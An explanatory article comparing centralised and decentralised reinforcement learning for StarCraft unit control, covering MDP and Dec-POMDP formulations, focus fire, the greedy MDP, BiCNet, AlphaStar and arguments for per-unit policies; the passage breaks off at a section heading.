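# Centralised and decentralised reinforcement learning for StarCraft unit control

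## Two ways to describe the same battle

Blizzard Entertainment released the real-time strategy game StarCraft in 1998 and StarCraft II in 2010. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other side's. Players distinguish macromanagement, the economy and overall strategy, from micromanagement, the moment-to-moment control of individual units in battle. Since about 2016, researchers have used micromanagement to test reinforcement learning methods, in which a program learns to act by trial and error.

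Researchers have set up StarCraft unit control in two ways. In the centralised version, a single program, the central controller, receives a complete description of the battlefield and gives an order to every friendly unit. In the decentralised version, each unit has its own policy, a rule that picks its next action from what that unit has seen. Although both versions run on the same game and often with the same units, they are closer to two different problems than to two approaches to the same one. Comparing their win rates is therefore of little use until it is clear how the versions differ.

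### Five Marines against five

*Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016) includes a task in which a program controls five Marines, which are infantry with guns, against five enemy Marines. The game runs at about 24 frames a second, and the program gives each Marine a command every 9 frames, or two to three times a second. It can order a Marine to step in one of eight directions, hold position, or attack a particular enemy. A Marine has 40 hit points. Each shot from its gun removes 6, and the gun then needs 15 frames before it can fire again, a wait that players call the cooldown. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy Marines with a hand-written script that sends them to attack and does not learn.

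Seven shots kill a Marine, since six leave it with 4 hit points. Suppose two groups of five Marines are all in range, stand still and fire at the same time. If both sides spread their shots evenly, every Marine takes its seventh hit in the seventh volley and all ten die together. If the friendly side instead puts seven shots into one enemy before moving on to the next, while the enemy still spreads its fire, the enemy Marines die one at a time and fire 23 shots over the seven volleys instead of 35. No friendly Marine takes more than five hits, so all of them survive.

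Players call this focus fire, and it can waste shots on a target that is nearly dead, which is called overkill. If all five Marines always shoot at the same enemy, their second volley does 30 damage to a target with 10 hit points left, so three of the five shots are wasted. By the same arithmetic, the battle now takes ten volleys and the enemy fires 30 shots. The friendly side still wins, but each Marine has only 4 hit points left.

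Real battles are messier than this, because Marines fire out of step and block each other's way, but the effect still shows. Usunier and colleagues tested simple hand-written rules against the built-in AI. In five-against-five battles, the team won 49 percent when each Marine picked a random target and stuck to it, and 96 percent when they all attacked the weakest enemy. In a larger battle of 15 Marines against 16, the attack-the-weakest rule won only 10 percent, while a rule that counted how many Marines were already shooting at a target and sent the rest elsewhere won 68 percent. Crowding probably explains some of that difference, since fifteen Marines get in each other's way trying to reach one enemy, but overkill seems the likely cause of much of it. Usunier and colleagues also report that a human expert can win every one of these battles by combining well-directed focus fire with pulling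 hurt Marines out of the line.

Units that can shoot farther than their pursuers can also kite them: they shoot, back away while their weapons reload, and shoot again as the enemy approaches, so the enemy spends the battle chasing them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three ranged Stalkers kiting five melee Zealots. Marines gain little from kiting other Marines, whose guns have the same range.

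A unit can kite by itself, but when units focus fire, whether a shot at a wounded enemy is useful or overkill depends on how many others are shooting at it at the same time. This dependence is the main reason to have one controller give all the orders.

### One decision-maker who sees everything

Reinforcement learning treats a battle as a series of choices, each followed by a reward. The learner starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, fights many battles, and adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. Usunier and colleagues used the damage dealt minus the damage taken in each step as the reward, so the learner had to discover that focus fire increases it. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, contrast reinforcement learning with planning, in which a program can compute a good policy from probabilities, known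 beforehand, of what follows each action. Nobody has written down those probabilities for StarCraft, so the learner has to act in the game and learn from what the engine produces.

Before any learning starts, someone has to decide what the policy receives and what it chooses. The simplest arrangement is a Markov decision process, or MDP, with a joint action. It has these parts:

- $S$, the set of states. A state $s$ describes every unit on both sides: type, position, hit points, cooldown.
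- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$, the set of joint actions. $A_i$ holds the commands open to unit $i$, and a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is one command for each of the $n$ friendly units.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward for that step, a single number for the whole team.
- $h$, the horizon, which is the number of steps the battle can last.

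A policy $\pi$ maps each state to a joint action, and the aim is the policy with the largest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Many papers set no fixed horizon and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. It therefore includes weapon cooldowns, because two battles with identical positions and health will unfold differently if the enemy's guns are ready to fire in only one of them. The MDP does not treat the enemy as a decision-maker, because the enemy follows a fixed script. Its behaviour is part of the transition function $T$, along with bullets and collisions. If the opponent were also learning, the battle would be a two-player game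 instead of an MDP.

The difficulty starts with the number of joint actions. At the beginning of the five-against-five battle, each Marine has 9 movement commands (the eight directions and staying put) and 5 possible targets, or 14 commands in all. The Marines' commands can be combined freely, so every 9 frames the controller chooses among $14^5 = 537{,}824$ joint actions. The number shrinks as Marines die; three friendly Marines against two enemies leave $11^3 = 1{,}331$. With a sixth Marine on each side, the battle would start with $15^6$ joint actions, a little over 11 million, and a full game peaks at around 400 units, according to Usunier and colleagues.

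A controller could give any of these orders, but it doesn't need to score each one separately. If the value of a joint action were the sum of the values of each Marine's command, five lists of 14 numbers would be enough. The sum is wrong when Marines overkill an enemy. If the seventh shot kills it, an eighth in the same volley adds nothing, even though each shot has the same value when scored on its own.

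### Several decision-makers who each see a part

The decentralised version needs a larger model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato define it by keeping all the parts of the MDP and adding a few:

- $D = \{1, \dots, n\}$, the set of agents, here one per friendly unit.
- $O_i$, the set of observations that unit $i$ can receive. In the StarCraft battles of Samvelyan and colleagues an observation covers a circle around the unit.
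- $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability that the units receive the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Unit $i$ gets only its own component $o_i$.
- $b_0$, the probability of each starting state.

The team still shares a single reward, but there are now $n$ policies, one per unit. Policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ chooses unit $i$'s command from $\tau_i$, the unit's own history of observations and actions. The history matters because a single observation no longer determines the state. For example, a Marine that saw an enemy step behind a ridge does better to act as though the enemy is still there.

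Units cannot exchange messages unless the modeller defines them as actions that one unit takes and another observes. In Oliehoek and Amato's formulation, the units also do not observe the reward while they act. A Marine that received the team's reward at each step could infer from a sudden jump that an ally far outside its view had just killed an enemy, which would reveal something about a part of the map that its observations are supposed to hide.

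Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), attribute the difficulty of Dec-POMDPs to two features, the hidden state and the need to coordinate from private information. Either can occur alone, as when a single scout cannot see the whole map, or when a team that can see everything still has to coordinate.

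### What "centralised" runs together

The words "centralised" and "decentralised" cover several design decisions that can be made independently. A designer decides whether a policy receives the global state, one unit's local observation, or something in between. The designer also decides whether units' orders are chosen jointly, so that one Marine's order can depend on another's, or separately. Training may follow the same restrictions as play or relax them.

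In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for using decentralised policies. There may be too many joint actions to handle, or the units may be unable to see or communicate enough. They note that the second reason can apply even when there are few joint actions. They also note that a simulator can provide the full state during training, even if the units won't have access to it later.

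In the same paper, Foerster and colleagues describe earlier StarCraft programs, including that of Usunier and colleagues, as controllers that see the full state, command every unit, and can use orders such as attack-move, a built-in command that walks a unit into range and then fires. In their own decentralised battles, each unit sees only a small area, chooses its own actions, and has no attack-move. The two settings therefore differ in at least three ways that a single label can hide. A gap between their win rates may come from the separate choices, the narrow sight or the missing command.

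Human players face an intermediate case. StarCraft's "fog of war" lifts only around a player's own units, so the player sees the pooled views of the whole army, which is less than the full state but more than any one unit sees. The player can give orders to every unit, within the limits of one screen and two hands. Oliehoek and Amato reach the same case by starting from decentralised control. If every unit could broadcast its observation instantly, without noise or penalty, the team would act as a single decision-maker that sees only part of the state. This controller would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything the team has seen and done, and use it to choose joint actions.

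In a tight skirmish, every enemy may be within some Marine's sight, so the pooled views can add up to the whole state. The pooled controller is then as well informed as one that reads the state directly, while each Marine alone still sees only part of it. Oliehoek and Amato call a problem of this kind a Dec-MDP. In the worst case, it is as hard to solve as the general Dec-POMDP. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from splitting the information among the units, not only from hiding it.

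### Two Marines and one wounded enemy

A toy example makes the differences easy to count. Two Marines, A and B, face two enemies, one on the left and one on the right. One enemy has 10 hit points left and the other is at full health, and the wounded one is equally likely to be on either side. Each shot removes 6 hit points, so both Marines must shoot the wounded enemy to kill it in this volley. The team scores 1 if they kill it and 0 otherwise. A can see the enemies' hit points. B can hit either enemy but cannot see their hit points.

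A central controller that sees the state orders both Marines to shoot the wounded enemy and scores 1 every time.

Separate policies score ½. Marine A can always shoot the correct target, but B has no information about which target that is. If B shoots left with probability $p$, the team succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p)$, which is ½ whatever $p$ is, so more training does not help.

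Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, treat situations like this as Bayesian games, that is, games in which each player holds some private information, its type $\theta_i$. A plan $\beta_i$ gives player $i$ an action for each of its types. When all players share one payoff $u$, the best joint plan is

$$\beta^* = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, u(\theta, \beta(\theta)).$$

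Here A has two types (it sees the wound on the left or on the right) and so four plans, while B has one type and two plans. Of the eight combinations, four score ½ and four score 0. One that scores ½ has both Marines always shoot left, so A's better eyesight doesn't help the team as long as B cannot act on what A sees. On their account, a whole Dec-POMDP is a chain of such games, one per time step, in which a unit's type is its entire history of observations and actions.

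If A can send one message, "left" or "right", without penalty before the volley, the score goes back to 1. One bit is enough because A only has to convey which of two enemies to shoot.

The example is artificial in giving the Marines only one volley and no time to react. With one more decision, A can shoot first, and B can join in on the next volley if it can see where A is aiming. The enemy then dies a little later than it might have. Oliehoek and Amato make the general point that if one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, they have a communication channel, even if nobody calls it that. In a StarCraft battle, the mark is often a movement or a shot. How much a team loses by deciding separately therefore depends on how quickly units' actions reveal information to their teammates, and on how much a delay of about 9 frames matters.

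Varying who can see the wound gives the following best scores for the single volley.

| Who can see which enemy is wounded | Separate policies, no messages | One controller with pooled views | One controller with the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Marines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | ½ | ½ | 1 |

### When separate execution costs nothing

The result in the top row holds far beyond this example. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns one joint action to each state. This policy can be split among the units. If the plan for state $s$ is $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, then unit 1's part is "in state $s$, do $a_1$", and so on for the rest. When every unit sees the state and follows its part of the same plan, the five Marines do exactly what a central controller would have ordered, so they don't need the central decision-maker that Oliehoek and Amato call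 a "puppeteer".

Both Marines have to follow the same plan. Suppose both enemies are equally wounded and both Marines can see that. Shooting left together is optimal, and so is shooting right together. If Marine A follows one optimal plan and Marine B the other, they shoot different targets and the team scores 0. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) studies this problem in multiagent MDPs, cooperative games in which all agents share one utility function. Its remedies are conventions imposed beforehand, such as always taking the leftmost target, and learning, in which the agents settle on a convention through experience. If each Marine instead flips its own coin to choose between left and right, they disagree half the time, whereas one coin that both can see would keep them together.

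When every unit sees the full state of the battle and shares a plan, "decentralised" describes how the team carries out the plan and doesn't limit how well it can play. If separate policies with full sight do worse than a central controller in an experiment, the cause must be a difference in training, type of network, or available commands.

With partial sight the ceilings do come apart, and always in the same direction. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis prove an ordering of the values that each arrangement can reach at best:

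$$V_{\text{separate}} \;\le\; V_{\text{pooled, one step late}} \;\le\; V_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; V_{\text{full state}}.$$

The term after $V_{\text{separate}}$ is the value when units share everything they observe, but with a one-step delay. For the two Marines, when only A can see the wound, the four values are ½, ½, 1 and 1. The second value is still ½ because A's message arrives after the volley.

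The ordering holds because a better-informed controller can always imitate a worse-informed one. A controller with pooled views can run the separate policies itself, giving each one only its own unit's observations, so it can do at least as well as they do. A controller with the full state can generate the observations that the units would have received and run the pooled policy on those. Oliehoek and Amato use the same ordering in search algorithms, where the values of the better-informed cases serve as optimistic estimates for the decentralised one. The full-state value is the loosest estimate, and it gives too little credit to actions that gather information. For example, a controller that already sees everything has no reason to send a Marine up a hill to look around, though that may be the best move for a team with limited sight.

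This ordering compares the best possible policies, which a learner may not find. A central controller that has to search among half a million joint actions can easily do worse than five modest policies that each search among 14. The ordering also doesn't determine how large the gaps are in a given battle. Tessera and colleagues trained standard decentralised methods on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, including SMAX, a fast reimplementation of StarCraft-style battles, and compared policies that had memory with policies that reacted only to the current observation. Memory was needed for high returns in only 43 percent of the scenarios. This suggests that much of the information hidden from units in these tasks is either unimportant or soon visible again. However, it is indirect evidence about the gap to full sight, because two policies with the same narrow view can perform equally well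 and both do worse than a controller that sees the whole field.

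## One controller that sees and commands every unit

Each side in a StarCraft match has one player, who sees what all of that side's units see and commands every one of them. Modelling the side as a single decision-maker therefore matches how people play, and splitting the army into separate decision-makers that each see less adds a restriction that is not in the rules. Usunier and colleagues modelled the side as a single decision-maker in 2016. They set hidden information aside and treated the multiplicity of units "only as a means to structure the action space".

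A central controller also needs no convention for breaking ties, since it can pick a target and send every unit there. No set of separate policies can beat the best central policy, so a researcher who starts with separate policies accepts a limit on performance that may be lower, usually without knowing by how much.

Planning is also easier, in theory, when the controller sees the full state. A unit that acts on its own history needs a command for every history it might have, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each step. By the count in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, two units with two commands and two possible observations each have $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ joint policies over three steps, and $2^{62}$, more than four billion billion, over five. In an MDP, a planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the best joint action in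 each state. StarCraft learners don't enumerate policies like this, but the count gives some idea of the complexity a designer avoids by letting the controller see everything.

The designer still has to handle the huge number of joint actions, and most of Usunier and colleagues' method deals with this problem.

### Choosing for one unit at a time

Usunier and colleagues describe a battle as an MDP with a finite number of steps and no discounting. An action is a list with one command for each friendly unit. The game carries out the whole list at once, so the order in which the controller writes the commands doesn't affect the battle. The controller can therefore choose commands one unit at a time, basing each on those already in the list.

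They call the resulting decision problem the greedy MDP. Its states have the form

$$\tilde{s} = (s,\; a_{1..k},\; u_{k+1}),$$

where $s$ is the state of the battle, $a_{1..k}$ is the list of commands chosen so far, and $u_{k+1}$ is the unit whose turn it is. The only choice in such a state is one command for $u_{k+1}$. While the list is incomplete, the battle stands still and the reward is zero. Once the last unit has its command, the game runs on, and that last choice receives the reward for the whole team.

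In a fight of five Marines against five, the controller scores 14 commands for the first Marine and takes the best, then does the same for the second, and so on. It computes $5 \times 14 = 70$ scores instead of one for each of the 537,824 joint actions. Suppose one enemy has 10 hit points left, so two shots will kill it. The controller assigns it to the first Marine and then to the second. By the third Marine, it has already assigned two shots, so a third would be wasted and a different target scores higher. Similarly, if left and right are equally good, the first Marine's command breaks the tie and the others follow it.

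It may seem that choosing one command at a time must lose something compared with weighing whole lists, as greedy methods often do. Here it doesn't have to. Write $Q^*(s, a)$ for the total reward the team can expect if it takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and plays perfectly afterwards. Then

$$\max_{a} Q^*(s, a) = \max_{c_1} \max_{c_2} \cdots \max_{c_5} Q^*\big(s, (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_5)\big),$$

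where $c_i$ is the command for the $i$-th Marine. The correct score for the first Marine's command is the value of the best list that begins with it. A first Marine that maximises this score leaves the best complete list within reach, the second keeps it within reach, and the fifth completes it. The argument works for any order of the units, because no reward arrives and nothing moves until the list is full.

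The argument holds only if the scores are correct. Usunier and colleagues state this as a requirement that the family of policies has enough capacity, meaning that the network can represent the scores the argument needs. This is especially demanding for the first Marine's score, which has to account for the best replies of the four others. There are also still many combinations. With a fixed order of units, the controller might have to choose the next command after any of 41,371 partial lists of commands in each state of the battle, counting the empty list. It visits only five of these lists per decision, but the network has to generalise well across the rest.

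Training can also make the scores inaccurate. Suppose that killing the enemy on the left takes two Marines and is worth 3, while pulling the first Marine back is worth 2 whatever the second one does. If the controller is still choosing between left and right at random for the second Marine, it scores shooting left with the first at only 1.5. It therefore pulls the first Marine back and never learns to have the second join the attack. With correct scores, shooting left is worth 3 from the start. The greedy MDP makes coordination possible, but the controller still has to learn it.

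The controller could also build the list by scoring every pairing of an undecided unit with a command and taking the best pair each time. For five Marines, this takes $70 + 56 + 42 + 28 + 14 = 210$ scores, and the total grows with the square of the number of units. Alternatively, it could choose the next unit and then that unit's command. Usunier and colleagues drew the next unit at random, so they needed no scores to choose it. They acknowledged that some orders may be easier to learn than others, but did not investigate this because their experiments needed the speed.

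### How the network scores a command

The score for a command such as "Marine 3 attacks enemy 2" depends on every unit's position and health and on what the other Marines are about to do. Usunier and colleagues give the network this information as a table with 17 columns and one row for each unit on either side. Eight columns hold attributes such as the unit's type, side, hit points, shield, weapon cooldown, the type of command it is carrying out, and the type it has just received for the next step. The other nine hold the distances from that unit, its current target and its next target to the deciding unit, the deciding unit's current target, and the target of the command being scored.

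The network identifies units by distances because the game labels them with arbitrary numbers that a network can't learn much from. A distance of zero between a friendly unit's next target and the target under consideration, for example, means that the friendly unit and the unit being commanded would shoot the same enemy. Usunier and colleagues supplied no ready-made tactical quantities, such as the expected damage of an attack or whether a target is in range, so the network had to learn these from the reward.

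The number of rows in the table varies between battles and falls as units die, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed size. The controller therefore passes each row through the same small network, which turns it into 100 numbers, and pools the results by taking the average and maximum of each number across all units. This always gives 200 numbers, and the order of the rows doesn't affect them. A second small network takes these numbers, together with whether the command is an attack or a move, and produces the score.

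The controller observes and commands every unit, but it applies the same scoring function to each Marine in turn instead of having a separate slot for each unit. In principle, the same function can control an army of any size.

### Exploring with a whole battle at a time

A learner has to try things it would not normally do, usually by replacing a command with a random one now and then. This works badly for an army. If the learner replaces one command in ten, all five Marines follow the plan in only 59 percent of decisions, and with fifteen Marines the figure falls to 21 percent. A change of tactics also has to last several seconds, or ten or more decisions in a row, before anyone can tell whether it was good. Usunier and colleagues found that random commands mostly disorganise the units, which then lose quickly and leave the learner with little useful feedback.

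They added randomness to the policy instead of the commands. The final score is a sum of the features that the network computes, weighted by a vector $w$. Before each battle the learner draws a random direction $u$ and uses the weights $w + \delta u$, where $\delta$ is a small step, until the battle ends. The army therefore fights under one consistent but slightly altered policy, which might, for example, favour nearer targets a bit more than usual.

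After the battle, the learner moves $w$ towards $u$ if the rewards were positive and away from it if they were negative. The idea comes from methods that estimate a slope using only the values of a function:

$$\nabla f(w) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{\delta}\, f(w + \delta u)\, u\right],$$

where $f(w)$ is the expected reward with weights $w$ and $d$ is the number of weights. With a single weight, $u$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the right-hand side becomes $\big(f(w+\delta) - f(w-\delta)\big)/2\delta$, the slope between two nearby points. Methods of this kind are called zero-order because they never differentiate $f$.

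Estimating slopes this way is slow when there are many parameters, so Usunier and colleagues use it only for the last layer. They pass the estimate back through the rest of the network by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust earlier layers. They call the whole algorithm a heuristic, and the best argument for it is that it won more battles. Its justification ignores that changing the parameters can change which command scores highest, and they keep only the sign of one ratio that would otherwise grow without bound.

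Rewards also shrink during a battle, since fewer units do less damage. To handle this, the method divides the total future reward by a scale for the current state, which can be as simple as the number of units still alive. This keeps the totals between −1 and 1 without changing which command is best, because the totals for all commands in a given state are divided by the same number.

### Win rates, and some rules that were hard to beat

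Usunier and colleagues compared their zero-order method with two standard learners. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the future reward of each command and chooses the command with the highest estimate, except for some random choices during training. A policy gradient method samples commands at random and raises the probability of those followed by more reward. All three methods used the greedy MDP, so the differences in their results come mostly from exploration and learning, not from how centralised the control was. The table gives the share of 1,000 test battles that each method won against the built-in AI.

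| Battle | Best hand-written rule | DQN | Policy gradient | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v. 5 Marines | .96 | .99 | .92 | 1.00 |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots on each side | .83 | .61 | .69 | .90 |
| 15 Marines v. 16 Marines | .81 | .13 | .19 | .79 |
| 15 Wraiths v. 17 Wraiths | .20 | .16 | .14 | .49 |

All the methods worked in five-against-five battles, but the zero-order method outperformed the others by a wide margin in larger ones. The DQN's results also depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, and during training it sometimes lost what it had learned.

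In the 15-against-16 battle, the zero-order method won 79 percent of the time, more than the other learners but no different from two baselines that involve no learning, given the noise in 1,000 battles. Sending every Marine after the nearest enemy won 81 percent, as did sending no commands at all, which leaves the units to the game's built-in AI. The built-in AI does so well because its Marines wait in place while the enemy walks towards them, which more than makes up for being one short. The nearest-enemy rule does well because Marines that stand close together tend to share a nearest enemy, so they focus their fire to some extent without all picking the same target.

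The Wraith battle is better evidence for learned central control. Wraiths are aircraft that can overlap, so they don't get in each other's way, and a volley of six kills one. The learned controller won 49 percent of battles, compared with 20 percent for the best rule and 10 percent for the built-in AI. The policy gradient controller had learned to send all fifteen Wraiths after one target, which wastes nine shots in the opening volley. The zero-order controller had learned to split its fire but still assigned more than six Wraiths to a target, perhaps to allow for losses. Neither this controller nor the variants tested learned to move units efficiently, for instance by pulling a badly hurt unit out of the fight as human experts do, so the learned controllers fell well short of the best central policy.

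Because the network accepts any number of units, Usunier and colleagues could also test a trained controller on battles with different numbers of units. The zero-order controller trained on 15 Marines against 16 won 80 percent of battles at 15 against 15 and 82 percent at 18 against 18, where the best rules won 97 and 98 percent. At 18 Marines against 20, it won 17 percent and the DQN controller won none, while sending no commands won 63 percent. Training carried over much better in the Wraith battles. The controller trained on 15 Wraiths against 17 won 99 percent at 15 against 15, and 76 percent at 18 against 20, where the best rule won 71 percent.

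Collisions are a more likely cause of the Marines' poor results than the network's averaging over units. Marines that bump into each other on the way to a target lose firing time, and larger armies have more collisions. Sending no commands and attacking the nearest enemy both keep the Marines fairly still, which is probably why those rules still worked in the larger Marine battles. Averaging could hurt because it gives the network the share of the army shooting at a target rather than the number, and seven shots kill a Marine whatever the size of the army. But the Wraith controllers used the same averaging and performed adequately.

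### Linking the units inside the network

*Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017), from University College London and Alibaba, proposes a different way to coordinate the units' choices, called BiCNet. The paper describes the battle as a game between two sides that share one state, then fixes the enemy's policy, which turns the game into an MDP.

In BiCNet, each unit's part of the network receives an observation shared by all units and its own local view. A recurrent network links these parts. Recurrent networks normally read a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and carry a set of numbers forward from each item to the next. In BiCNet the sequence is the list of friendly units. One pass runs from the first unit to the last and another runs back, so every unit's command can depend on what every other unit has received. The units always appear in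 the same order, which gives them different roles and helps to break ties. As in the greedy MDP, all units share the same parameters, so the size of the network doesn't depend on the size of the army.

Unlike the controller of Usunier and colleagues, BiCNet outputs three values for each unit: the probability of attacking rather than moving, an angle and a distance. It aims attacks at a location rather than at an enemy chosen from a list, so the units also have to learn to hit enemies.

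Peng and colleagues present the units in BiCNet as agents that communicate, but Foerster and colleagues describe the system as a centralised policy that conditions on the entire state. Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, also count it among the centralised controllers. This classification seems right because BiCNet needs the whole team's current inputs to compute any one unit's command, so a Marine cut off from the others could not run its part alone.

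BiCNet differs from the greedy MDP mainly in what passes between the units. In the greedy MDP, each unit's choice takes account of the commands already given to earlier units. In BiCNet, the units exchange hidden values before any of them has a command, and whether each unit attacks is then drawn separately. Two Marines can therefore share all their information and still have one attack while the other moves, unless their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The advantage is that information flows in both directions, so the first unit in the order can respond to the situation of the last. Peng and colleagues tried to interpret the hidden values but could not identify any definite meaning in StarCraft. In a toy task where three agents had to report the sum of their private numbers, the values they passed along did behave like running totals.

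BiCNet won 92 percent of battles with five Marines against five, 71 percent with 15 Marines against 16, and 53 percent with 15 Wraiths against 17. Peng and colleagues also built a version of the greedy MDP with whole-battle exploration in their own system, and it won 91, 63 and 42 percent. Each figure comes from 100 test games, so differences of 8 or 11 points could be due to chance. The gap was clearer with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings, which are fast melee units. BiCNet won every game there, and the greedy version won 88 percent. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones from Usunier and colleagues, because the two groups were evidently not running quite the same battle. The built-in AI, controlling the friendly side, won 44 percent of the Wraith battles here and 10 percent in the earlier tests.

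The comparison also included a simpler central controller, a fully connected network. It won 8 percent of games with five Marines against five, where the built-in AI won 72 percent, and almost none against 30 Zerglings. It also needed retraining whenever the number of units changed. Seeing and commanding every unit is evidently not enough by itself. The successful controllers use the same parameters for every unit and have an explicit way to make one unit's command depend on the others.

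Peng and colleagues got more tactical movement from their units than Usunier and colleagues could. Their Marines learned to kite, and four Dragoons learned to take turns drawing an Ultralisk's attention, with the threatened ones backing off while another fired. These descriptions come from recordings of selected episodes, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis is qualitative.

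### Control through the fog of war

One objection to a controller trained on the full game state is that it would lack that input in a real match, where the fog of war hides part of the state from every player. Usunier and colleagues conceded a similar point, writing that decentralised control was probably the relevant framework for full games.

A central controller can use the army's pooled views instead of the full state. It can still choose commands one unit at a time, and the best such controller still performs at least as well as the best team of separate policies. But because it no longer observes the full state, its problem is not an MDP, and it needs a memory of what the army saw earlier. Something must also collect the units' views in one place, which StarCraft does for every player but a group of robots without radios could not do.

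*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that used a controller of this kind to play full matches of StarCraft II. Its input is a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units and other objects, which omits enemy units hidden by the fog. Like a human player, AlphaStar has a camera that covers part of the map, and it receives only the owner, type and position of visible enemies outside the camera. It also receives some information that people have to infer or remember, such as the exact cooldown of a visible enemy's weapon. A recurrent network serves as its memory. The opponent's observations were used only during training, to help estimate who was winning, and the policy never received them.

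At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of command, the group of its own units that should carry it out, a target, and the delay before it next looks at the game, rather than a list with one command per unit. That gives about $10^{26}$ possible actions. To handle this many, it chooses the parts in sequence, each depending on the parts already chosen, much as the greedy MDP does with lists. This works for any joint choice because the probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each conditional on the ones before it.

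DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its program had reached the top league of human players. Vinyals and colleagues placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked players with all three of the game's races. A single controller that has a memory and combines what all its units see can therefore run an army and its economy better than nearly all ranked players. Three years earlier, Usunier and colleagues had considered a learned controller for the full game out of reach.

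AlphaStar is weaker evidence about micromanagement. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and its rating reflects strategy and economy as well as fighting. It was also limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, while Usunier and colleagues' controller sends five Marines about 67 individual commands in the same time. AlphaStar can send a whole group at one target with a single action, but dividing the group's fire or pulling back one hurt Marine takes further actions, which count towards the limit. Raising the limit made AlphaStar weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest this may be because it then put more of its learning into small-scale tactics than into varied strategies.

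## One policy per unit, acting on what that unit can see

AlphaStar could control a whole army centrally because StarCraft shows the player what every unit sees, instantly and without the units having to communicate. Outside the game, someone has to build the communication link between the units and a central controller. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes central control as assuming something like "fast, free and perfect communication". The first argument for separate policies is that some teams lack such communication.

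### When nobody can collect all the views

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box. Sending messages takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so it may be best for them to communicate only occasionally. Between messages, each robot has only its own sensors to rely on, and a planner has to work out beforehand what each robot should do.

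*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, describes a 27-gram drone so light that its stabilising controller typically has to run more than 500 times a second. The slower loop that controls its position runs about 100 times a second, so a computer on the ground running that loop would have ten milliseconds to collect every drone's view, choose actions and reply. The computer could instead send destinations less often and leave both loops to the drones, so the argument for deciding on board is strongest for decisions that cannot wait, such as avoiding a collision. Sending every drone's video to one place also takes more energy and bandwidth than drones of this size can spare.

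In other examples, decisions are less urgent and agents are farther apart. Foerster and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles and the routing of packets through a network, and Samvelyan and colleagues add distributed sensing and energy distribution. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) uses a city's traffic lights, where each junction measures its own queues, arrivals and waiting times and decides whether to extend or switch the current phase. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2019), a review, lists cost, scalability and robustness as the advantages over a central controller. The traffic example illustrates robustness, since a city with one controller loses control of every junction when that controller fails.

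Supporters of separate policies also point to the size of the joint action space. In the battle of 15 Marines against 16, Usunier and colleagues count 24 commands per Marine, which makes $24^{15}$ joint actions, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$. Fifteen separate policies score only 24 commands each, 360 in all. But a central controller can also manage with 360 scores, as the greedy MDP does by going through the Marines one at a time. The advantage of separate policies over this approach is that all the units can choose at once, each on its own hardware, without waiting to learn what the others have chosen.

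Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding the best separate policies is NEXP-complete, even for two units. MDPs can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, but no algorithm can do this for every problem with separate policies, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. The case for separate policies is that a real team often has no alternative, not that they are easier to plan optimally.

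Real teams usually exchange some information, though. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, flew pairs of quadrotors outdoors to chase a third. Each pursuer ran the same policy on its own computer and detected obstacles with its own laser scanner. The pursuers also sent each other their positions and velocities, and the method assumes that when one sees the target, the others know where it is. Each drone therefore chose its own movements using partly shared information. The traffic lights may also exchange information with neighbouring junctions.

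### Taking the full view away

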